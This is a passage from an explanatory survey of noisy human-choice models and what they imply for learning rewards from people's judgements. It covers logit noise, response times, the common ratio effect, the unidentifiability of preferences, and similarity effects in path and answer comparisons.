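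This works only because β depends on which answer the judge chose. If all four judgements had a β of 0.5 because the question was hard, the right answer's fitted reward would be 2.2 lower than the wrong answer's, and the mistake would double. A low β reduces the weight of a judgement, but it also implies that any given split of votes reflects a larger difference in reward. Horter and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this calculation. In their smaller test, a β based only on the question gave 9.4 percent correct answers, compared with 9.9 percent for a constant β and 54.6 percent for a β based only on the choice.

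Their formula is therefore not a model of how people choose. In the Linda example, it gives the right choice a probability of 0.91 and the wrong one 0.47, which add up to more than one. In effect, the formula overrides some of the votes with the language model's assessment of which judgements are sound.

For these tests, Horter and colleagues simulated labels instead of collecting judgements from people. The questions had known answers, and the labels favoured the biased answer three to one. The larger data set had about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases.

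| Language model | Correct answers, larger data set |
|---|---|
| Before training on the labels | 42.4% |
| After training with β = 1 | 1.8% |
| After training with a β for each judgement | 67.6% |

Performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed. The improvement depended on how well the evaluator could detect each bias. Compared with constant β, the method gained over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the evaluator detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, and at most one point on the four that it detected with less than 55 percent accuracy.

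The results show that training can succeed despite systematically wrong labels if the evaluator is capable and there is a right answer. But many judgements of language models concern tone, length or political balance, where there is no right answer to check against. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret judgements only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly.

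### Response times

Developers can also record how long a judge takes to choose. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time may show how much more the judge values the chosen option.

In 2021 Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed how response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. They assumed that a person decides faster when the difference in value feels larger. Under this assumption, if the person has chosen A at least as often as B by every possible cut-off time, then A is at least as valuable to them on average.

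Suppose A feels better than B by 5 on 40 percent of occasions, and B feels better by 1 on the rest. The person picks B 60 percent of the time, so an analyst using the logit rule would conclude that B is better, although A is better by 1.4 on average. The test avoids this error because it ranks neither option above the other. Choices of A come faster, so A is ahead at early cut-off times, but B is ahead by the end.

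Most work on reward learning makes the stronger assumption that judges follow the drift-diffusion model, the standard account of decision times in psychology. The model has a running total like that of decision field theory, but the total moves continuously, with drift μ equal to the difference in reward. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that this model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model if the analyst ignores the times. With σ = 1 and boundaries at ±1/2, β is 1.

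The average finishing point of the running total equals its drift multiplied by the average time, so

μ = θ × [2P(A) − 1] / (average time)

An analyst who knows θ can use this to calculate the difference in reward. The table gives decision times as a share of the time a judge takes when two answers are equally good.

| Difference in reward | Judge picks the better answer | Average decision time |
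|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

The judge almost always picks the better answer whether the difference is 5 or 10, so choices alone can hardly distinguish the two, but the average response time at 10 is half that at 5. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes an earlier paper, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), in which using response times as well as choices made learning substantially more data-efficient. The 2025 paper extends the approach to neural-network reward models and designs the training objective so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the rewards.

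Decision times can also help to separate strong preferences from careful judgement. Ada's choices fitted both a value of 3 for accuracy with β = 1 and a value of 1 with β = 3. If the noise in the running total is the same in both cases, the second explanation requires boundaries three times as far apart and decisions that take nine times as long. The comparison between people remains incomplete, though, because halving someone's values, boundaries and noise together changes neither their choices nor their decision times.

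Pooling judges can also distort the estimate. In the earlier example, 60 percent of people preferred A by 1 and 40 percent preferred B by 4, so B was better by 1 on average. Applying the formula for μ to their combined choices and times puts B ahead by only 0.29, because people with mild preferences take longer and so count for more. An analyst can in principle correct this by giving fast judgements more weight, or can estimate each group separately. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) estimates each group separately, with several judges of each type. It proves that a model given only examples of a new type's choices cannot always adapt to that type's rewards, and shows that this limit no longer applies when response times are added.

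These methods depend on people spending most of the recorded time deciding. If reading the answers takes as long as deciding between two equally good ones, an analyst who ignores reading time will estimate a true difference of 5 as 1.4. Psychologists have extended the model to include such delays, but when language models write the answers, the delay varies with their length.

Slow decisions are also ambiguous. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength, on the grounds that larger differences in utility lead to faster decisions. But Shubatt and Yang found that people also take longer when the trade-offs are harder. A judge may take several minutes to find a wrong drug dose, yet care about it more than anything else in the answer. And a judge who clicks on an answer without reading it appears to have a very strong preference. A model that uses response times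 therefore needs to allow for trembles, or it may give the most weight to the most careless judgements.

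## When noise looks like a preference

Much of the evidence against expected utility consists of patterns in choices between lotteries. Noise alone can produce some of these patterns, so an analyst who assumes the wrong kind of noise may infer preferences that people do not have.

### The common ratio effect

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent of people took the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both chances by four, and 65 percent chose a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect, and it is closely related to a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

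The switch violates expected utility theory. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the advantage of the sure sum in the first pair is u(3,000) − 0.8u(4,000). Dividing both chances by four divides this advantage by four without changing its sign, so anyone who prefers the sure sum should also prefer the 25 percent chance of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, explains the switch by giving extra weight to certainty.

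But a smaller advantage also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose someone follows expected utility with logit noise, and β times the advantage of the sure sum is 2. They take the sure sum 88 percent of the time. In the scaled pair, β times the advantage is 0.5, and they pick the safer lottery only 62 percent of the time. If the two choices are independent, they switch from the sure sum to the larger prize 33 percent of the time and switch the other way 7 percent of the time. The first switch is about 4.5 times as common as the second, although the person's preference never changes. The economist Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that an experimenter could mistake this pattern for a violation of expected utility.

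However, logit noise cannot fully explain Kahneman and Tversky's result, because it cannot make a person pick the option they value less most of the time. Even in a group whose members differ in tastes and precision, if everyone follows expected utility with logit noise and 80 percent take the sure sum, at least 56 percent must pick the safer lottery in the scaled pair. Kahneman and Tversky found that 35 percent did. Either some participants violated expected utility or their noise took another form.

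### Valuations instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, examined the second possibility by allowing any amount of noise in each pair, provided each person picks their preferred option at least half the time. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs. They always take the sure sum but choose at random in the scaled pair, while everyone else always picks the larger prize. Then 67 percent of the group take the sure sum and 33 percent pick the safer lottery in the scaled pair, though nobody's preference has changed. Under the paper's assumptions, noise alone can lower the safe share by up to 50 percentage points, so even Kahneman and Tversky's fall of 45 points does not show that anyone's preference changed.

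McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked 900 people online to state values. In one task, participants gave the sure sum they valued as much as a chance p of winning $30. In the matching task, the experimenters multiplied both chances, 1 and p, by a ratio r, and participants gave the prize they would value as much, at chance r, as a chance rp of winning $30. Under expected utility, the two answers differ only through noise. Someone who gives certainty extra weight should state less in the first task, because a smaller sum is enough to match the gamble when it is certain.

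The appendix to McGranaghan and colleagues' paper gives results for all 15 combinations of p and r in the experiment. The second answer was lower on average than the first in 12 of them. Prospect theory, fitted to the first answers, had predicted that it would be about $3 to $9 higher in all 15. In six combinations, significantly more participants gave a lower second answer than a higher one. The reverse was true only for p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, where 140 participants gave a higher second answer and 104 a lower one.

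That combination is almost the same as Kahneman and Tversky's. When participants stated the larger prize instead of the smaller one in another version of the task, the results for the same combination favoured the common ratio effect by 174 to 79. McGranaghan and colleagues concluded that there is no systematic preference of this kind. Their data support that conclusion for the gambles they tested as a whole, but less well for the part of the range that earlier experimenters had studied.

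The same participants also made ordinary choices. In the two cases below, the scaled pair multiplied both chances by 0.4.

| First pair | Took the sure sum | Picked the safer lottery in the scaled pair | Switched in the expected direction | Switched the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22, or a 90% chance of $30 | 69% | 50% | 32% | 14% |
| $5, or a 50% chance of $30 | 23% | 35% | 5% | 17% |

The first row looks like the common ratio effect and the second like its reverse, but each time the participants' valuations leaned slightly in the opposite direction. Noise explains both rows, because lower probabilities bring the choice shares closer to half, whichever option most people prefer. Experimenters will therefore tend to find the effect when they offer attractive sure sums and the reverse when they offer poor ones.

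Noise can also distort valuations. Suppose a participant's utility is √x, so that an 80 percent chance of $30 is worth $19.20 for certain. If noise raises or lowers the gamble's utility by 0.5, the participant states $23.80 or $15.10, which average $19.45. When both probabilities are multiplied by r = 0.25, the same noise shifts the utility of the stated prize four times as much. The answers become $40.70 and $5.70, which average $23.20. The curve of the utility function produces this difference in averages, which looks like the common ratio effect.

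This bias would make the effect easier to find, so it cannot explain why McGranaghan and colleagues mostly failed to find it. Counting how many people gave a higher second answer avoids the bias, but the count is itself unbiased only if the noise is symmetric. Logit noise also fits the data poorly. At r = 0.2, it should make each person's second answer five times as variable as the first, but with p = 0.8, the standard deviation across participants was $7.46 for the second answer and $7.06 for the first. Differences between people and the limits of the answer scale make this comparison less clear, but McGranaghan and colleagues also concluded that expected utility with equal noise on every lottery does not fit their data.

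### When choices and valuations disagree

Since the 1970s, experimenters have found that people look more cautious when they choose between lotteries than when they put a value on them. Many psychologists inferred that people have no stable preferences and construct their preferences as they answer. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow if one method is noisier than the other.

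Suppose everyone thinks a gamble is worth $14, and an experimenter offers $15 instead. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $4 affects their choices, 60 percent take the $15. If the noise in their valuations has a standard deviation of $1.20, 80 percent value the gamble below $15. The two percentages differ even though everyone has the same stable preference. But stable preferences do imply that the percentages fall on the same side of 50, if the noise and the differences between people are both symmetric and are independent of each other.

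O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 comparisons from two studies by McGranaghan's group. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72 percent of the first set and 80 percent of the second. But the data contradicted stable preferences by more than chance could explain in only 20 percent of the first set and 12 percent of the second.

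The test is weak, as a stronger one shows. In the second set, the same people made choices and gave valuations, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could estimate the average preference behind each method, assuming normal distributions. Across 84 valuation tasks, they rejected the hypothesis of equal averages about 80 percent of the time. Choices implied more risk aversion in roughly half of the tasks and less in the other half. So the two methods do seem to measure different things, but without the general caution in choices that earlier researchers reported. Some rejections may come from the assumption of normality, since the valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the average.

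### Violations that noise cannot explain

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) defends the common ratio effect against the claim that it is mostly noise. The paper first questions where the noise enters. If the noise affects the utility of money, as in the random parameter model, scaling the chances by r multiplies both sides of the comparison by r and leaves the choice probability unchanged. A fall from 88 to 62 percent would then violate expected utility.

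For analysts who don't want to rely on that model, they recommend a stricter test that counts the effect only if the majority choice switches between the two pairs. Under a wide range of noise models, a single person who follows expected utility will not show the effect on this test, because the preferred option remains the more likely choice in both pairs. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations and found the effect in 59 percent of the designs and its reverse in 10.5 percent. Under the stricter test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 41 percent and the reverse in 7 percent. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, they find each in 10 percent.

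A group can fail even the stricter test without anyone violating expected utility. Suppose β times the advantage of the sure sum is 4 for 60 percent of people, and the others strongly prefer the gamble. With r = 0.25 and logit noise, 59 percent of the group take the sure sum, but only 44 percent pick the safer lottery in the scaled pair. The majority switches because the people with the milder preference make more mistakes in the scaled pair. Tests that allow for every such mixture, however, detect almost no violations. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people who followed prospect theory, the most permissive test rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the stricter one rejected it in 9,727.

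Having the same person choose repeatedly avoids the problem of mixed groups. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) had 115 students in Zurich answer each question 11 times and recorded how long they took. One question offered a choice between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80 percent chance of 21 francs, and its scaled version divided both probabilities by four. They applied the response-time test of Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, which revealed a clear preference in 89 percent of cases.

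| Set of lotteries | Participants with a clear preference in both pairs | Preferred the gamble to the sure sum | Preferred the larger prize in the scaled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94 | 9% | 61% |
| Second | 95 | 12% | 65% |
| Third | 97 | 14% | 52% |

In the first set, at least half of these participants must have changed preference in the direction that Kahneman and Tversky described. If people decide faster when the difference in value feels larger, which is plausible for short lotteries like these, then noise that averages zero cannot reconcile this result with expected utility, whatever the noise's shape and however it differs between pairs. The method applies to the random parameter model as well as the logit rule.

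These results are compatible with those of McGranaghan and colleagues, because the two experiments covered different gambles. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances for a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory. The person switched in only 383, always when the sure sum was within 20 percent of the gamble's average payout. Many people seem to give extra weight to certainty in gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's. Noise exaggerates the effect in some experiments and hides or reverses it in others. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) later mapped preferences over a wider range of gambles and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains.

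### Careless people and measured risk aversion

Noise can also make people with the same preferences look different. Economists often measure risk aversion by counting a person's safe choices in a list of ten, like the one Drichoutis and Lusk used. Suppose two people with the same preferences would both make three safe choices on a certain list if they made no mistakes. One picks the wrong lottery 10 percent of the time and averages 3.4 safe choices. The other does so 30 percent of the time and averages 4.2, so the more error-prone person looks more risk-averse. On a list where both would make seven safe choices without mistakes, the averages are 6.6 and 5.8, and the more error-prone person looks less risk-averse.

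Ola Andersson and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a large sample of Danish adults. Earlier studies had reported that people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability are less risk-averse. Andersson and colleagues used one list on which mistakes inflate measured risk aversion and another on which they reduce it. People with higher scores appeared less risk-averse on the first list and more risk-averse on the second, probably because cognitive ability is related to how many mistakes people make and has little to do with their taste for risk.

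In 2020 the same group recommended that experimenters balance the lists so that mistakes push in both directions, and that analysts let the amount of noise vary with the same personal characteristics as risk aversion. Either precaution can fail on its own, because a list balanced for the average person is unbalanced for someone unusually cautious, and a statistical correction depends on the assumed form of the noise.

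### Misperceived amounts

In these examples noise distorts an analyst's estimate of risk aversion. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed in 2021 that it can also cause people to avoid risk. They wanted to explain why people refuse small gambles with favourable odds. Matthew Rabin had shown in 2000 that expected utility cannot easily explain this. Under expected utility, someone who would refuse a coin flip to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin flip to win any sum, however large, or lose $1,000.

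In Khaw, Li and Woodford's model, people want as much money as possible on average but perceive amounts imprecisely, much as they perceive the brightness of a light. The noise affects the logarithm of an amount, so it grows in proportion to the amount. People correct for the noise by moving each impression part of the way towards the amounts they usually see. The correction is sensible because an unusually large impression is probably an overestimate, but it also makes the prize and the sure sum seem closer together than they are.

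Let w be the share of the difference in logarithms that remains after the correction. A person choosing between a sure sum C and a chance p of a prize X is then equally likely to pick either when

w × ln(X/C) = ln(1/p)

If perception is perfect (w = 1), a person choosing between $10 for certain and a 0.58 chance of a prize is indifferent when the prize is $17.24. If w is 0.9, the prize must be $18.32. CRRA utility with ρ = 0.1 gives the same tipping point, as does ρ = 1 − w for any other w, so an economist who located the tipping points would conclude that the person's utility of money is curved.

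A helper should act differently under the two explanations. If the curve is real, the helper should decline a gamble for $18 at these odds. If perception is the cause, the helper should accept, since the gamble pays $10.44 on average and the person would agree after working it out. The explanations also lead to different predictions: if misperception is responsible, risk aversion should increase when amounts are harder to read or compare, and people who choose less consistently should be more cautious.

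Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, extended the idea to valuations. They asked people how much they would pay for lotteries and found that, for a given probability of winning, the logarithm of the amount rose linearly with the logarithm of the prize. The size of the stakes affected how much risk people would accept and whether they avoided or sought it. A model in which noisy perception caused every departure from risk neutrality accounted for the pattern quantitatively. This does not rule out some curvature of utility, but it shows that the pattern can be explained without any.

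### Biases that become part of the reward

A reward model can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose that people who judge a chatbot's answers tend to skim them and take length as a sign of quality. Their choices then follow

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(1) − V(2)] − b))

where V is the value they would assign after careful reading and b is the bias in favour of answer 1 when it is longer. A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model estimates a reward difference of β[V(1) − V(2)] + b. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5, with β = 1, and b is 1.5, the longer answer receives a reward 1 higher, and the developer trains the language model to give it.

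Random mistakes are less harmful here. They lower β, which shrinks the difference between the two rewards but leaves the better answer ahead. With more judgements, the developer can estimate that difference more accurately, but b remains. The fitted model will still predict new judgements correctly, because the new judges also skim.

Adding b to the model would not let the developer distinguish a judge who likes long answers from one who is misled by them, because only the sum of the two terms can be estimated from the choices.

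### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from irrationality

Suppose someone sets an alarm every evening, turns it off every morning and misses the train. They may care more about sleep than about the train, or they may want to catch the train but lack the willpower to get up. Their behaviour is even consistent with wanting to miss it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

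An analyst can describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The logit rule with a given β is one planner. If the analyst puts no limits on the planner, every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner will always produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing the person in more environments can identify the reward function only if the analyst knows the planner.

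An analyst might hope to settle the matter by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that this doesn't help. They point to three explanations that fit any behaviour:

1. The person maximises a reward that gives a point for doing whatever they in fact do.
2. The person has the opposite reward and always does the worst thing possible.
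3. The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Each explanation needs a program that reproduces the behaviour, plus a few extra lines. No other explanation can be much shorter, because any planner and reward that together generate the behaviour are a program for it. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to describe a person's wishes and failings separately. An analyst who relies on simplicity therefore has no reason to prefer the realistic account. Nor can the analyst rule out the second explanation, under which a helpful system should do the opposite of what it should do under the first.

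Despite the theorem, we can sometimes know what other people want. When someone curses on seeing the train leave, we conclude that they wanted to catch it, because we assume that such outbursts express frustrated wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that we cannot derive them from any amount of observed behaviour. Economists rely on them too. McGranaghan and colleagues assumed that noise in valuations is symmetric, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assumed that strong preferences lead to fast decisions. These assumptions are much weaker than a complete theory of human error, but they were enough to answer a narrow question about certainty.

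Rohin Shah and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a program could learn people's biases from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness turn rewards into actions. To get round the impossibility result, one version started with tasks whose rewards were known, and another assumed that the person was close to rational. Learning the bias sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong one. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Shah and colleagues suggested combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

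Tasks with known rewards probably give developers the most useful measurement. A developer could write pairs of answers that are equally accurate and clear but differ in length, and ask the same judges to compare them. If the judges pick the longer answer 82 percent of the time, b is about 1.5. Subtracting this from the fitted difference of 1 in the earlier example puts the shorter answer ahead by 0.5, which is correct. The correction assumes that the judges skim real answers as much as test answers, and that they don't enjoy the extra length. The developer could check the second assumption by telling judges that the two answers contain the same information and asking which they would rather read.

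## Similar options and options the observer does not list

The sum in the logit rule runs over every option the person could have chosen, so an analyst using the rule has to list those options. The list can be wrong because it counts several versions of one option as separate options, or because it differs from the options the person had in mind.

### Debreu's buses

Dividing the logit probability of A by that of B cancels the sum and leaves

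P(A)/P(B) = exp(β[V(A) − V(B)])

The odds of choosing A over B depend only on those two options, whatever else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Luce took it as an axiom. The economist Gerard Debreu objected to it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used recordings of classical music, but a later version with buses is better known.

Suppose commuters find a car and a red bus equally good, and half of them take each. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. The logit rule keeps the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally good, so it predicts that the car's share will fall from one half to one third, with each bus also taking a third. More plausibly, half the commuters would keep driving and the rest would split between the buses.

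Suppose half of commuters drive and a quarter take each of two buses that differ only in color. An analyst who fits the logit rule with β = 1 will conclude that the car is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than either bus. If the company withdraws the blue bus, the analyst will predict that two thirds of commuters drive, but only half will.

In a random utility model, the error comes from giving the blue bus its own independent shock, as the logit rule does. That would be reasonable if the buses ran at different times, because the blue bus would sometimes suit people when the red one did not. But two buses that leave together meet the same traffic, so the second adds nothing.

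A population can violate the property even if each member follows the logit rule. If half the commuters strongly prefer cars and half strongly prefer buses, the blue bus takes almost all its passengers from the red one. A mixed logit can reproduce this pattern. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Austin Benson and colleagues that found violations in many data sets.

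### Letting similar options share their noise

The usual remedy in econometrics is the nested logit, which sorts similar options into groups called nests. With the two buses in one nest and the car on its own, the formula is

P(car) = exp(βV(car)) / [exp(βV(car)) + (exp(βV(red)/λ) + exp(βV(blue)/λ))^λ]

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independent the two buses' shocks are. When all three options are equally good, the share of commuters who drive is 1/(1 + 2^λ). At λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit rule, and a third of commuters drive. At λ = 0.5 the share is 41 percent, and it approaches one half as λ approaches zero.

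The same parameter makes choices within a nest more precise. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a commuter choosing between two buses whose values differ by 1 picks the better one 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a bus and a car with the same difference in value. Savage's child, who found two bicycles easier to compare than a bicycle and a pony, fits this pattern. The shared shocks also explain why similar options take customers mainly from each other.

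An analyst can also keep Thurstone's normal shocks and let them correlate. If the shocks to the two buses have a correlation of 0.8, and all the options are equally good and equally noisy, 43 percent of commuters drive. This approach needs no nests, but the number of correlations grows quickly with the number of options.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe another remedy, the attribute rule of the economists Faruk Gul, Paulo Natenzon and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. The person first chooses an attribute, with probability proportional to its desirability w, and then chooses among the options that have it. If "car" and "bus" are the only attributes and are equally desirable,

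P(red bus) = w(bus) / [w(car) + w(bus)] × 1/2 = 1/4

and the car keeps its half. If "red" and "blue" also have some appeal, say a fifth of the appeal of "bus", the car's share is 42 percent when both buses run.

To learn how similar people find the options, an observer needs to see choices among at least three of them. When the car and the two buses are equally good, commuters who choose between any two of them split evenly whatever the correlation, which affects only choices among all three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove for normal shocks in general that, with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average values and correlations produce the same pairwise choices. If people instead pick the best of three, their choices determine both the average values and the correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the scale.

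They tested the correlated model by predicting which of two items a person would prefer from the same person's ranking of four others. For simulated people with strongly correlated tastes and no favourites on average, the model was right 79 percent of the time, while the logit rule did no better than chance. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the model's accuracy was at most about two percentage points higher than the logit rule's, because some items were more popular than others.

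The two models differed more when they were used to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The best menu under the logit model was two kinds of tuna. Under the correlated model, it was one kind of tuna and sea urchin, which divides people and appeals to those who care less for tuna. More people in the test group found their favourite on the second menu. An assistant that suggests several options to a user has the same reason to avoid near-copies.

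### Demonstrations with many near-copies

Commuters have a few distinct ways to travel, but someone who guides a robot arm to a cup can vary the movement by a millimetre at any point, so nearly every path has countless near-copies. Some paths have many more than others. Under the path rule, N equally good paths together have the same weight as one path whose reward is higher by (ln N)/β. A narrow gap between two obstacles has room for few variants, so the rule predicts that people will seldom go through it, even if they like that route as much as the open one.

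The number of near-copies also affects what an observer learns. Suppose one path passes to the left of an obstacle, three near-identical paths pass to the right, and β = 1. The observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to prefer the left by 1 unit of reward or the right by 1 unit.

| Side the person takes | Belief that they prefer that side, logit rule | Same belief, counting the right-hand paths as one |
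|---|---|---|
| Left | 81% | 73% |
| Right | 63% | 73% |

The logit rule makes the observer learn too much from the lone path and too little from the crowded side. Bobu and colleagues propose a correction called LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections":

P(path) = [exp(β × reward of the path) / d(path)] / [sum of the same expression over all paths]

Here d(path) is the path's total similarity to every path on the list, including itself. Similarity is greatest for paths with identical features, such as length and distance from the obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. If three paths have identical features and resemble no others, each has three times the d of a path on its own, so together they have the weight of one path.

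Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people recruited online, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. One group of 40 saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and one good path on each side, and 47.5 percent chose the left. The other 37 saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. Given the first group's choices, the logit rule predicts that 23 percent of the second group will choose the left. LESS, which here treats the right-hand paths as one, predicts 47.5 percent. The actual share was 41 percent.

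Bobu and colleagues found that this share differed significantly from the logit prediction (p = 0.01) but not from the LESS prediction. However, the share represents only 15 people and is compatible with any true share between about 26 and 57 percent. Their test also treats the 47.5 percent as exact, although it comes from 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value for the logit rule to about 0.08. The result is therefore some evidence against the logit rule, but not conclusive. It also doesn't establish how far people treat similar paths as one option, since a nested logit with λ = 0.25 would predict 41 percent. Participants also chose from a handful of drawn paths, which is very different from moving an arm through open space.

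In simulations with known rewards, each rule recovered the reward better when the simulated person followed that rule, so the case for using LESS depends on whether people behave as it assumes.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. An arm can take too many paths to list, so the program compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers tested whether ten different samples would lead to similar conclusions about what the person wanted. In the laptop task, with a single demonstration and samples of up to 100 paths, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the logit rule. With 300 paths or more there was no difference. When the program pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the logit rule was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suspect that a few demonstrations in sparsely filled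 regions dominated its conclusions every time. Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy, but they could not measure accuracy because they did not know the participants' true rewards.

### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

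The logit rule shows how large the error is. Suppose β = 2 and the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer the flashy pack by 1 or the dull one by 1. If it lists both packs, the purchase raises its belief in a preference for the flashy pack to 88 percent. If it lists only the pack the shopper noticed, the probability of buying that pack is 1 whatever the shopper's tastes, so the belief stays at 50 percent.

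Freedman and colleagues used simulated mazes containing lava to compare different mistakes a robot can make about a person's options. A simulated person showed the robot the best path available to them. Using a list of paths that differed from the person's, the robot then inferred a reward and acted on it. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

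| Mistake in the robot's list | Did the person have the best path on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person did not have | No | 0.23 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row. When the person had the best path available, mistakes also made almost no difference on average. Swapping the two lists turns the mistake in the first row into the one in the second and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the regrets cancel if the person would show the same path from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur either way round. But individual regrets varied widely in both directions, and a designer who always errs the same way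 cannot count on them cancelling.

The last row is far worse because the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one case the person had only two paths, both long and full of lava, and showed the slightly better one. The robot's list left out the worse one and included several shorter, safer paths that the person could not take. The demonstration was the worst path on that list, so the robot concluded that the person preferred long paths through lava. If the robot had listed every path the person could take, the list would have included one worse than the demonstration, which would have limited how far the inference could go wrong.

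Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. The worst case is a good reason to do so, although the small gain in the table's second row could easily be due to chance. But a longer list of paths is also likely to contain more near-copies, which also distort the logit rule, so the advice works best together with a correction for similarity. The simulated choices were also simpler than people's, because the lists were mostly random and the simulated person never made a mistake.

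Cundy and Filan address the problem by modelling what people consider. Their traveller, who never thinks of borrowing a bicycle, chooses among familiar routines. In their model, a person uses the logit rule to choose among routines as well as single actions. The observer sees only the actions, so the program adds up the probabilities of every sequence of routines that could have produced them. Cundy and Filan tested the model on Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Including routines greatly improved predictions of which article a player was trying to reach.

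### Comparisons of answers

When a developer shows a judge two answers, the developer knows all the judge's options, and no third answer can take choices away from a similar one. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that similar answers can take choices from each other when judges choose among three or more.

Xu and colleagues give an example with the answers "dog", "cat" and "feline", where "cat" and "feline" mean the same thing. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer cats. If judges pick the best of the three answers, "dog" gets 40 percent of the votes, while "cat" and "feline" get 30 percent each. A developer who fits the logit rule to these votes gives "dog" the highest reward, even though most judges prefer cats. If judges instead compare two answers at a time, "cat" and "feline" each beat "dog" 60 percent of the time and tie with each other. The logit rule fits these results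 exactly and gives both a higher reward than "dog". Choices among three answers thus mislead a developer who assumes independent shocks, but a developer needs such choices to estimate correlated shocks. They also find that some less common training methods can fail even when judges compare only two answers at a time.

Pairwise comparisons give only partial protection when judges disagree. Fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate, which depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose judges compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, food or art. Sixty percent prefer romance to food, half prefer romance to art, and 65 percent prefer food to art. The table gives the average win rates if judges compare every pair equally often.

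| Descriptions in the data | Romance | Food | Each art description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 55% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| One romance, one food, two near-identical on art | 53.3% | 56.7% | 45% |

Adding a second description of art, the least popular topic, moves food ahead of romance even though the judges' preferences have not changed. This happens because food does well against art, and the data now contain more comparisons with art. The fitted model still satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the predicted odds between two answers depend only on their rewards, but those rewards depend on which answers the developer collected. If all the judges shared one reward function and followed the logit rule, the extra description would not change the other rewards.

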